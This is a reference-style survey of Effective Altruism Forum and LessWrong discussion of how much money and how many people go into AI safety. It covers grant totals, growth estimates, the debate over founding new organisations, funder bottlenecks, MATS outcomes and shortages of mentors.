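# Effective Altruism Forum posts on AI safety funding and talent

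## How much money and how many people do the posts count in AI safety?

The Effective Altruism Forum is a public discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where a donation or a career does the most good. Many of them have chosen AI safety. Forum writers use the term to mean technical research and policy work that aims to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, and most exclude fairness, privacy and similar concerns. Their posts often also appear on LessWrong, a site with many of the same readers.

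Counts of money and people help Forum readers make decisions. A student may be choosing between research training and taking a well-paid job and donating part of the salary. Someone with a project needs to know which funders make grants of the right size, and a donor wants to know whether the field could use more money productively.

A few funders supply most of the philanthropic money. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Most of the money given away by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and part-time evaluators advise on the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, often to individuals, until it closed in August 2026. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors and recommends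 grants for them to make.

The counts bear on an argument about what the field lacks. Forum writers call a field "funding-constrained" if a little more money would help it most, and "talent-constrained" if a few more skilled people would. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), Stephen McAleese suggested asking whether the field would gain more from one more talented person or from that person's salary, say $100,000. The salary is worth more if money is short and an organisation could use it to hire a good candidate at once, while the person is worth more if money is plentiful and good candidates are so rare that the salary would sit unspent. The answer also depends on the standard candidates must meet, since raising it makes talent look scarcer. McAleese estimates in the same post that an employee costs about twice their salary in total, so it would be fairer to compare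 one researcher with $200,000. He concluded that money, talent and leadership all held the field back to some extent.

### Adding up the grants

Estimates of total spending made before 2023 were rough. McAleese collected three: $9 million for 2017 from the Centre for Effective Altruism, $40 million for 2019 from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and $10 million to $50 million for 2020 from the philosopher Toby Ord. For the overview, McAleese instead identified the AI safety grants in the funders' public databases and added them up by year.

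Funders also give to each other, so adding up their totals counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, according to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023), a report on the fund's grants. McAleese therefore subtracted those transfers from Coefficient Giving's total and counted the money only as LTFF spending.

The tally for 2023 counts about $46 million from Coefficient Giving, $30 million from SFF and $4.3 million from the LTFF, or roughly $80 million in total. The LTFF figure is uncertain because it relies on a guess that two thirds of the fund's $6.67 million in grants went to AI safety. The median AI safety grant, which is more useful to an applicant than the totals, was $257,000 at Coefficient Giving, $100,000 at SFF and $25,000 at the LTFF. Averages were far higher ($1.67 million at Coefficient Giving) because a few very large grants account for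 much of the money.

Large grants also make the totals for single years unreliable. An $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley, covered five years of work but is counted entirely in 2021. The same year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, received $665 million in cryptocurrency. McAleese left out this gift, which would have dwarfed everything else in the chart.

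Funding for 2022 is hard to count because of the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund opened in February 2022 and shut in November, when the exchange went bankrupt. In that time it became one of the field's larger funders, with grants of $5 million to the research organisation Ought and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell. Grants made after 11 August were at risk of being reclaimed by the bankrupt estate, so McAleese counted only those made up to the start of August, which came to about $32 million. This may still be too high, since some grantees may never have received what the fund had promised. The LTFF was short of money in the following months. By its own estimate, the higher bar it had adopted would have ruled out 28% of its earlier 2022 grants. EA Funds reported that in July 2023 the LTFF held less than $1 million in reserve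 while spending about $1 million a month.

McAleese revised the overview in January 2025, adding the 2024 grants to the spreadsheet and the chart. The written profiles of the big funders kept their 2023 figures, so they are less current than the note at the top of the post suggests. A table of 2024 funding in the comments on the LessWrong copy totals $189 million, corrected from $169 million after a reader found a mistake.

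### What companies and universities spend

AI companies pay for safety research out of revenue and investment, and no grant database records it. McAleese estimated this spending as what the companies' safety teams would cost if they were nonprofits, multiplying team size by a cost per employee of about twice gross salary. The last column below uses the midpoint of each team-size range.

| Company | Safety team, 2023 | Gross salary | Cost per employee | Cost at midpoint |
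|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $5m |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $7.5m |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $15m |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $3m |

The midpoints add up to $30.5 million. McAleese's own model, which uses the full ranges, gave an estimate of $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

The team sizes and salaries are estimates, and the only observed figure, each company's total staff on LinkedIn, isn't used in the multiplication. Doubling the salary is a rule of thumb that McAleese drew from the tax returns of two nonprofits with different ratios: total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood Research. With the same salaries and midpoint team sizes, the lower ratio gives a total of about $27 million and the higher about $55 million.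 The rule is also applied inconsistently, since doubling Anthropic's $360,000 gives $720,000, but the table lists $600,000. McAleese thought the total was conservative because companies probably spend far more on computing power than a nonprofit could.

University spending was even harder to estimate. McAleese's model gave a range from $220,000 a year, counting only academics within effective altruism, to $64 million, counting all other academics too. The best guess was $1 million, because Coefficient Giving and similar funders already paid for most of the academic groups. A US National Science Foundation grant programme added $10 million for 2023, though Coefficient Giving provided a quarter of the money for that two-year programme. An older forum post had estimated that academia contributed as much as effective altruism, by counting a discounted share of all research on robustness, transparency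 and similar topics. The two estimates of academia's contribution differ almost entirely because the writers counted different work as AI safety.

The amounts for the three funders, the companies and the universities, plus about $2 million from small donors, add up to about $125 million for 2023. The company estimate makes up a quarter of that total.

### The money in 2025 and 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the closest thing to a successor. Manifund runs a website where people post projects and donors fund them publicly. It updates the Bulletin as news arrives, so the figures here are as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars.

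| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| SFF | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| LTFF and its successor | 1.2 | 4 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
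| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
| **Sum** | **566** | **1,852** |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 column and 54% of the 2026 column. Most of the expected growth comes from organisations that were already giving. Manifund's writer said in an earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* that the big funders, except the OpenAI Foundation, had been around for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. A commenter on McAleese's overview had predicted that the Future of Life Institute would raise the field's funding by half once it gave away a tenth of its fortune each year, but its published grants for 2025 total only $7.08 million, by Manifund's count.

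The totals may count some money twice because Manifund, unlike McAleese, did not remove transfers between funders. The overlaps it documents for 2025 are small. For instance, the Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund, so that money may appear in two rows. Longview could be a larger case. McAleese left it out of the overview partly because much of its money seemed to come from Coefficient Giving, and if that was still true in 2025, some of its $60 million is counted twice. Omissions, on the other hand, lower the total. The table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which was probably making grants by then, and it leaves out governments and the companies' own safety teams.

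The largest row also depends on a choice of categories. Manifund counted $409 million by adding up every public grant from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks in general ($85 million). Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people for the field. Using that figure instead of Manifund's lowers the 2025 sum to about $508 million, of which Coefficient Giving still accounts for 69%. The apparent ninefold rise from McAleese's $46 million in 2023 to Manifund's $409 million in 2025 is less reliable, because McAleese picked out individual grants and Manifund counted whole funds. Coefficient Giving's own figures, $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025,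 are safer to compare.

The 2026 column is a forecast, and Manifund has already revised parts of it substantially. In the summer, it expected $350 million from Longview. A note in the earlier version explains the calculation: the running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and Manifund doubled that increase to estimate the full year. By November, Manifund had switched to a $200 million target from Longview's hiring materials, on a page Longview has since taken down. The SFF estimate rose from $30 million to $64 million after Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor and contributed $29 million.

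The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is the least reliable of the large numbers. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, announced in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", and Manifund extrapolated the $250 million from that. By 1 November the foundation had still not published a list of the grants. Its programme also covers biological defence and the effects of AI on young people, and most forum writers would not count the latter as AI safety.

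The forecast of $1 billion for Coefficient Giving has better support. Coefficient Giving reported in September that it was on track to commit more than that in 2026, and that it had committed $352 million in August alone. But a commitment can cover several years, as the CHAI grant did on a much smaller scale. Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three. Organisations will therefore spend a good part of the 2026 money after 2026.

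Manifund has since tried to replace hand-made tables with a database called Trace. *Announcing Trace*, published at the database's launch in August 2026, listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding across more than 4,500 grants. By November the total had reached $3.5 billion. Anyone can download the grants, which makes the database easier to check than a spreadsheet. But an AI model assigns most of the labels that mark a grant as AI safety, and Manifund enters its best guess when a funder does not report its giving.

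### Counting the people

In a 2022 post, McAleese also estimated that the field had 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), 300 of them in technical research. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) raised the estimate to about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff at each worked on AI safety. The entries range from one-person projects to the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical FTEs, and the European AI Office, with 50 in policy.

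McAleese then fitted curves to the data. The number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and their staff by 21%. For non-technical work, both grew by about 30% a year. That must be an average, because McAleese fitted a straight line to the non-technical data, and percentage growth falls along a straight line. The technical rate has a more serious flaw. McAleese explained to readers that the model gives each organisation its present staff from the year it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. The curve rises only when a new organisation appears, not when an existing one hires, which makes the early years too high and the growth rate very likely too low. The two headcounts imply growth of 26% a year for technical staff, though some of the increase comes from organisations that McAleese had missed the first time.

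Readers pointed out both undercounts and overcounts in McAleese's table. It lists 10 FTEs at CHAI, but a researcher there put the number of technical staff at about 18. The same researcher said the table left out Chinese institutes and the many academics who do safety research without calling it that, and suggested that McAleese had really measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". McAleese agreed. The table lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on risks from advanced AI, and expected similar overcounting at other institutes with a broad focus.

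The table probably undercounts more than it overcounts. It lists 85 technical FTEs for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and leaves out Anthropic's policy staff. In a forum discussion of a figure of about 1,400 FTEs for the whole field, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, writing in a personal capacity, expected it to be too low because McAleese's 2025 numbers, and estimates built on the model, had missed company staff and academics. The grantmaker had no better number. In May 2026, forum writers were still asking for a reliable headcount for the year.

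For the argument about constraints, growth matters more than the totals. The sums in Manifund's table about triple between 2025 and 2026, while an increase from 1,100 to 1,400 people is about a quarter. Both measurements are poor, but an undercount of people could explain the difference only if the number of people missing from the tables had also tripled in a year.

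## Should there be more AI safety organisations?

Marius Hobbhahn (2023) argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that the number of people in AI safety was limited by how many the existing organisations could hire. Hobbhahn believed the field needed new employers because many capable people wanted to work in it and could not find a job. Hobbhahn had recently founded one such employer, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and warned readers that the post was "certainly biased" as a result. Recruiting for Apollo had also given Hobbhahn direct experience of the applicants, which few readers had.

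### The argument from rejected applicants

Hobbhahn accepted that people should normally join an existing organisation, learn from its senior staff and help it grow, but argued that AI safety in 2023 was an exception because existing organisations were turning away too many good people. Apollo was hiring at the time, and Hobbhahn thought its applicants alone could have staffed a handful of new organisations. Better-known employers were presumably rejecting even stronger candidates, as were training programmes such as MATS, a fellowship in which newcomers do research under a mentor.

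Rejected applicants could seek a grant and work alone, but Hobbhahn thought independent research suited few of them. The income is too uncertain for most people with a family or an established career, and many prefer to work in a team. Engineers at technology companies who would have accepted a safety job would not take that risk. Hobbhahn noted that most industries expect to train new staff for months, whereas AI safety organisations could insist on people who were useful from the first day.

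Hobbhahn also thought little would be lost even if more than half of the new organisations failed, because most of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work, and some might have joined teams that make AI more capable. After a failure, staff could take their new skills to another safety organisation. He did not expect new organisations to keep good people from the big AI companies, which had the money and prestige to hire them away.

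This reasoning applies better to junior staff than to founders. Ben West commented that most people able to found an organisation could also be middle or senior managers at an existing one, and would probably do more good there. So when a new organisation fails, the field loses the time of its founders as well as that of the funders who assessed it. Hobbhahn agreed that most people should not found an organisation. But existing organisations were hiring so slowly that a new manager might wait a long time for a team, and someone with an unusual research agenda might find no employer willing to pursue it.

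West also pointed out that large companies tend to grow by about the same percentage as small ones, and so add more people. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *There should be more AI safety orgs* had favoured expanding existing groups for similar reasons, but changed their mind after talking to people who worked there. Larger groups had proved harder to manage and slower to change direction, and their teams shared one reputation. A forum commenter thought careful planning could overcome this, and suggested that an organisation of 100 that wanted to double in a year could assign 20 people to recruitment and training, and start with 10 to 20 senior hires who would later coach the rest.

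### The size of the gap and the speed of growth

Hobbhahn guessed that available talent exceeded available places by a factor of 2 to 20. The lower figure counts people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting work. The higher one adds those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. Hobbhahn admitted to having no solid method and based the range on impressions of Apollo's applicants, people whom other employers and training programmes had rejected, and MATS graduates who struggled to find work. Hobbhahn withheld the underlying numbers because some of the information was private.

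Impressions like these can easily exaggerate the gap. One person may apply to Apollo, MATS and Anthropic in the same year and be counted as a rejected candidate by all three. Hobbhahn also didn't define "available spots", so the range can't be converted into a number of people. A LessWrong reader asked why some organisations advertised such high salaries if good candidates were plentiful. High pay would make sense if employers were competing for the few candidates who met a very high bar. In that case, the gap would be closer to 2 than to 20, or even below 2.

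Some replies supported Hobbhahn. One commenter, a machine learning engineer who had led a team and then done independent alignment research for a year and a half, had been rejected by many safety organisations. The comment later led to a job.

Hobbhahn's second argument was that existing organisations probably could not grow as fast as the field needed to. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo space programme about 400,000, while 100 to 500 people worked full-time on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If alignment is about as hard as either project, the field must grow roughly a thousandfold. Hobbhahn first assumed that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, would arrive in about 2040, so the field would need to grow tenfold every five years. But Hobbhahn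 expected it by 2033 or earlier and wanted most of the growth to come early, which raised the target to tenfold every two years. Hobbhahn thought a handful of existing organisations might manage tenfold growth in four years, but probably not in two.

By comparison, the rise from 400 to 1,100 people in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* works out at about 40% a year.

| Pace | Growth per year | Years to grow tenfold |
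|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn's target | 216% | 2 |
| Possible with existing organisations, in Hobbhahn's view | 78% | 4 |
| Needed if transformative AI arrives around 2040 | 58% | 5 |
| Counted, all AI safety staff | 40% | 6.8 |
| Counted, technical staff only | 26% | 10 |

The technical row is the closer match to Hobbhahn's starting figure, which covered alignment. Growth has been well below even the pace for 2040, although the count misses many people.

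The thousandfold target is much less well supported than the growth figures. Most workers on the Manhattan Project built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and much of Apollo's workforce manufactured hardware. A fairer comparison with alignment would count only the scientists and design engineers. Both projects also had a definite goal and government funding, whereas alignment researchers disagree about what a solution would look like. Hobbhahn worked out what would follow if alignment were as hard as these projects, but gave no reason to think it is. Someone who expects powerful AI soon can still want the field to grow faster, but can't infer from the two projects how much faster it should grow.

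New organisations supplied much of the growth that followed. McAleese's table lists 30 technical organisations founded in 2023 or later, which account for 243 of the 604 technical FTEs. The largest is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and several of the others, including Apollo, existed before Hobbhahn's post. The 20 founded in 2024 and 2025 employ 107 people. Goodfire and Transluce account for 44 of them, and the median organisation has three. Because the table undercounts the AI companies' safety teams, existing employers probably hired a larger share of the newcomers than it shows.

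### Objections to founding more organisations

Some of Hobbhahn's critics thought the field lacked good research agendas and people able to lead them. Hobbhahn replied that people learn to lead research by doing it, and claimed to know many inexperienced people who could direct a group of three to ten. A new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work, or taking on projects that established organisations wanted to outsource. Hobbhahn gave much the same answer to the objection that mentors were scarce, which later posts developed at length.

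Before Apollo opened, Hobbhahn worried about finding operations staff, who handle finance, recruitment and administration, but afterwards thought that good candidates were plentiful and that outside groups could do part of the work. That now looks too optimistic. Weronika Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the evidence on hiring, lists operations among the hardest roles to fill, with senior people especially scarce. Many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, but very few meet the employer's expectations. Much of Zurek's evidence on this is anecdotal or unpublished, as was Hobbhahn's.

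A new safety organisation could also speed up AI development. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a large early grant, and OpenAI became one of the leading developers. Hobbhahn thought funders could limit the risk by backing leaders with a record of caring about safety, and noted that an organisation with less than about $50 million could not train a model near the frontier. But a small company can help the big developers without training such a model. When Ryan Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, called for more new organisations, a commenter predicted that many young founders would end up selling training environments to the big AI companies. Kidd, who works at MATS, knew of two such companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. The commenter answered that the business had only recently become profitable, and offered to bet that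 many more such companies would follow.

Another LessWrong reader feared that many small independent groups would leak dangerous information, quarrel, or fall into the "unilateralist's curse", where any group can take a risky step alone, so the most optimistic one decides for all of them. The reader preferred semi-separate teams controlled by a larger organisation, so that fewer people would see sensitive findings. Hobbhahn proposed consulting trusted outsiders before publishing such findings.

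Hobbhahn also addressed the claim that a few exceptional researchers produce most of the value, and so it hardly matters whether the rest find jobs. He replied that nobody can reliably identify those few in advance, and that they achieve more with a team around them. The claim also gives no reason to stop at 500 people instead of 10,000.

Another worry is that fast growth lowers standards. Kidd thought selective programmes could prevent this, and reported that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, while mentors' ratings and coding scores had risen. The commenter thought the typical MATS participant had become worse at reasoning about AI risk. On this view, a falling acceptance rate is weak evidence of higher standards, because a prestigious programme attracts people who learn to look like good candidates. Kidd and the commenter were partly judging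 different things. Kidd agreed that participants now spent more time on experiments and less on strategy, but considered this an improvement.

The AI safety field could grow within universities, without new nonprofits or companies. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that universities produced about 75% of AI publications and that 28% of new AI PhDs in the US took academic jobs, yet only a few academic groups worked on safety. The commenter conceded that perhaps only professors could start such groups, which would exclude most of the people Hobbhahn had in mind.

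### Why a new organisation might still get no money

Hobbhahn guessed that funders would support new organisations that met their standards, but had heard mixed messages. Thomas Kwa replied that funding was very tight. The Center for AI Safety had stopped hiring for lack of funds, the research organisation FAR could afford only one more research engineer in the coming months, and fewer than half of the latest MATS participants had received money for independent research. Another commenter objected that some of those participants may not have been suited to independent research, and that an organisation's inability to hire matters only if its work is valuable enough. Kwa later added that uncertainty about the organisations' impact made it unclear whether funding was a bottleneck.

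Ajeya Cotra, who was responsible for technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, then explained the position of the largest funder. Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety and might fund some new organisations, but Cotra gave several reasons why a founder could still find it hard to raise money there:

- All the teams that worked on AI were short of staff and could not evaluate every plausible grant.
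- Cotra was the only person who mainly funded technical research. One colleague was due to join in October, and building a team would take several months more.
- Cotra had started making grants in November 2022 and spent the first months on applicants affected by the collapse of FTX. Since then, existing grants and referrals from advisers had taken up much of the time, and the rest was for strategy and hiring.
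- Cotra had deliberately not invited open applications, because nobody would have had time to read them.
- New organisations, particularly those with young and inexperienced founders, often brought complications that academic and career grants did not. The same person therefore faced a higher bar as a founder than as an applicant for training money.
- Open Philanthropy had not worked out a policy on new research organisations, so each proposal needed an investigation of its own.

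More staff would have removed most of these obstacles, but the caution about inexperienced founders conflicts with Hobbhahn's view that fairly junior groups should get a year's funding if they have a reasonable plan.

A few days earlier, Linch, a manager at the LTFF, had given personal impressions of each possible source of money, but was confident only about the LTFF.

| Source of money | What held it back in September 2023, according to Linch |
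|---|---|
| LTFF | Too little money and no clear strategy; it needed a new chair |
| Open Philanthropy | Probably too few grantmakers and an unclear strategy; possibly a wish to save money for later |
| SFF | A structure that made it hard to hire excellent grantmakers, and uncertainty about its donors |
| Other funders concerned with the long-term future | Too little technical knowledge or boldness to fund what Open Philanthropy did not |
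| People who earn money in order to donate it | Probably substantial money, but no obviously good place to pool it |
| Governments and ordinary foundations | Long forms and slow processes, which organisations can handle better than individuals |
| The wider public and other billionaires | Interest was growing, but the amounts were hard to predict |

Even if its donations doubled, Linch expected the LTFF to prefer independent researchers and existing grantees to most new organisations.

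### Starter packages and incubators

Hobbhahn suggested that funders advertise a "starter package" and decide on applications quickly. In one version, a group of up to five would receive $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, to cover everything from salaries to computing. In another, five people would share $250,000 to $500,000 for six months. If the trial went badly, the group could disband.

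The large funders did not take up the idea in that form. In November 2025, Kidd was still asking them for a call aimed explicitly at new organisations, since Open Philanthropy's existing calls allowed such applications but did not encourage them. Incubators have appeared instead, including Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, Halcyon Futures and the Constellation Incubator. According to *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open*, Catalyze Impact, which works in London, helps founders find a partner and offers them mentoring, a stipend on request and introductions to donors. Its donor circle is open to people and organisations who can give at least $15,000 a year. Eleven organisations took part in its pilot in winter 2024–25, and Catalyze Impact reported that several had already received some money. Founders still have to persuade donors one at a time, which the starter package was meant to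 prevent.

MATS opened a track for founders in autumn 2026. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, the programme offers ten weeks of support, and more than 80% of fellows go on to an extension of six to twelve months, with $7,680 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing. A full year at those rates comes to about $188,000 per person, which is within Hobbhahn's range. But the money supports individual fellows, so a founder who wants to hire people must still find a funder.

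### Where MATS participants went

Hobbhahn also proposed that in a healthy field, at least half of MATS participants should get a job immediately after the programme, and wrote in 2023 that the field was not "even close to that yet". *Apply to MATS 9.0* (MATS, 2025) reported that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the area. These figures don't show whether the field now passes Hobbhahn's test, because they don't measure how many participants got a job immediately after the programme.

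One difference between the posts is what they count as work. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports that 78% of surveyed alumni from the first four programmes were working on alignment. This included 49% who were employed or doing an internship and 29% who were researching independently, which Hobbhahn regarded as a stopgap. Only 46% of those eligible answered the survey, and people with good news may have been more likely to reply.

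Timing also matters, because someone who spends a year looking for a job can count towards the 80% but not towards Hobbhahn's half. The best evidence on early outcomes is MATS's retrospective on its spring 2024 extension, a group of 36. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only two people (6%) worked at technical safety organisations. Another 33% were independent researchers, 22% were doing a PhD and 17% had found no employment. Even if everyone else had been hired for a safety job, only 28% of the group would have had one.

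More recent numbers don't settle whether the field now passes. A MATS analysis of a 2025 alumni survey notes that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond. Its table gives the share of each cohort at AI safety organisations as 83% to 100%, but its summary gives 50% to 80% or more. Most participants also now stay on for the extension with MATS funding, so they have no reason to look for a job right away.

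The 10% who co-founded start-ups are better evidence for Hobbhahn's belief that junior researchers can build organisations, though some may have co-founded the same company. The best-known example is Apollo, which Hobbhahn says in a MATS recruitment post "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". But Apollo also inspired his argument, so it isn't an independent test of it.

### Are founders scarce?

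Kidd argued in 2025 that the field's growth was limited mainly by a shortage of founders and training programmes. Researchers, Kidd wrote, have more status than founders and often better pay, and people who worry about catastrophe tend to dislike the risks of starting an organisation. Kidd runs a training programme, and admitted having a conflict of interest and less evidence than the claims deserved. The commenter who disputed MATS's standards agreed that more people should found organisations, but thought they should first show in public writing that they understood the problem. The commenter added that anyone who only wanted the field to grow could join a large organisation, which would have room for many people.

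Zurek looked for data in spring 2026 and found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders. The existing posts relied on anecdotes and on reasoning from vague information. Zurek guessed that tens of organisations start each year and that perhaps a few have a real impact. McAleese's tables list about 25 new ones for 2024, which fits the guess about how many start. Zurek suspected that the field could use more founders, but thought it might instead have enough founders and too little support for them.

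Zurek also knew of no incubator that had reported a shortage of promising founders, but Ben Snodin (2023) did report one in *Incubating AI x-risk projects*, about an attempt by the research organisation Rethink Priorities to launch new projects. Using about two and a half years of staff time, Snodin's team seriously considered 19 of about 300 ideas, looked for founders for four and was about to launch one. The team then gave up incubation as its main approach. Funding was harder to get than expected, AI projects needed founders with specialist knowledge and contacts, and the pool of founders was somewhat weaker than the team had hoped. Snodin had little confidence in the last finding. The team had carried out only one full search, for a project on careers in US policy, and could not offer much financial security, which may have deterred the most experienced candidates.

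## Is the shortage one of talent or of people who can supervise it?

A shortage of founders may be part of a wider shortage of experienced people, as McAleese suspected in 2023 after asking in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* whether AI safety lacked talent or money. The two are hard to separate because a lack of money for training programmes can leave the field with few good researchers, which in turn leaves donors with few projects worth supporting.

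McAleese used the summer 2023 MATS programme as evidence. It received 460 applications and accepted about 60 people, or 13%, so newcomers weren't in short supply. It cost less than $1 million, under $17,000 per participant, so money was probably not the obstacle either. McAleese guessed that few people could mentor in such a programme or create another. The figures fit that guess but don't establish it, because nobody knows how many of the 400 rejected applicants could have done useful research. The $1 million also excluded the salaries participants would need afterwards, and jobs and grants were hard to get in 2023.

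A higher bar for contributing makes talent look scarcer, but a reader of the LessWrong copy thought it was also a reason to spend more. In this view, if only a few people can contribute, the field should pay to find and train them, and the programmes that do this may be shorter of money than of candidates.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours decided that "talent" was the wrong word. It had promoted the idea of "talent gaps" since 2015, but readers had taken it to mean that any capable person could help, so it advised them to name the missing skill instead. For AI, it listed machine learning researchers who could start new lines of work, people able to run a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff, strategy researchers who could clarify confused questions, and policy experts suited to influential government posts. Jobs with such narrow requirements are hard to fill, but they are also hard to get. A typical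 employer accepts 1% to 10% of applicants, so even one keen enough to triple that rate would reject at least 70%.

80,000 Hours also pointed out that an organisation can lack both money and skilled people, or lack neither but have managers with no time for more staff. Higher pay may not help much. If ten people earn the same and their employer raises everyone's pay by 10% to attract an eleventh, the hire adds about twice the old salary to the wage bill.

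### How supervision limits growth

Suppose a field has 100 supervisors and each can look after four juniors. It has 400 places for juniors, however many people apply. If a tenth of the juniors become supervisors within a year and newcomers replace them, the field then has 140 supervisors and 560 places, 40% more than before. The yearly growth rate is the number of juniors per supervisor multiplied by the share of juniors who become supervisors each year, minus the share of supervisors who leave. Hobbhahn's target of tenfold growth in two years, or 216% a year, would require 54% of juniors to become supervisors every year at four juniors per supervisor, even if no supervisor left.

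A field can be short of supervisors partly because it has not paid for them. Higher salaries might attract experienced researchers from companies and universities. Hiring a research manager, who keeps projects on track and helps newcomers with problems, might allow a mentor to take six juniors instead of four.

Hobbhahn agreed in 2023 that mentorship was a huge bottleneck, but thought the field could promote people sooner. In his view, many fairly junior people would already make decent mentors because they had managed others in earlier jobs or had good research intuitions. Many of the most capable mentors worked at big AI companies, where they had excellent colleagues, high pay and plenty of computing power, but little reason to take on newcomers. He thought new organisations would create jobs in which people could learn to mentor by doing it.

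In the illustration, Hobbhahn's proposal would raise the share of juniors who become supervisors above a tenth. The gain would shrink if inexperienced mentors took longer to make their own juniors independent, and Hobbhahn gave no evidence either way. People willing to mentor have become easier to find, at least at MATS. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who offered for winter 2026, so any shortage there now is of mentors who meet its standard.

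### What employers told MATS

MATS has twice interviewed people in the field about the staff they need. It carried out the first 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, partly to check the common claim that AI safety mainly lacked research leaders. It sorted researchers into three types:

- Connectors develop new research directions and link theory with experiments.
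- Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results, usually within an existing research agenda.
- Amplifiers understand the research well enough to contribute, but do the most good as managers and communicators.

| Where they would work | Most wanted in 2024 | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
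| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The claim about research leaders was only partly right. Small organisations usually had a Connector as founder, who had more ideas than staff to pursue them. These organisations were generally short of money, and they began to need managers as they approached 20 people. Many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. A MATS contributor inferred that each research agenda could have taken on over 100 Iterators but for a lack of managers and, to a lesser extent, money. The contributor estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten hires.

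Interviews with existing employers are a poor guide to how many new research directions the field needs, because most of those employers already have a direction. A commenter compared the interviews to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about the needs of organisations that did not yet exist. A researcher on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, thought the table gave managers too little weight, because the team considered a manager its most important hire.

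For the second study, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical organisations told him they lacked senior people to supervise juniors, even when they had money. Each senior researcher could mentor only a few people before the quality of supervision fell. Employers therefore looked for candidates who could set their own direction and contribute immediately, and they relied heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. A fellowship gives them months to watch someone work. Some interviewees thought even three months was too short to tell independent researchers from people who did well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates.

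A shortage of supervisors caused only part of the delay. Some large organisations had enough senior staff to grow but could not get internal approval for more positions. The AI companies preferred to fill jobs adding safety methods to products with their own engineers, who already knew the systems.

AI tools had raised hiring standards further. Interviewees found that experienced engineers noticed and corrected badly designed AI-generated code, while juniors often accepted it and left software that someone had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, which would reverse the low demand of 2024.

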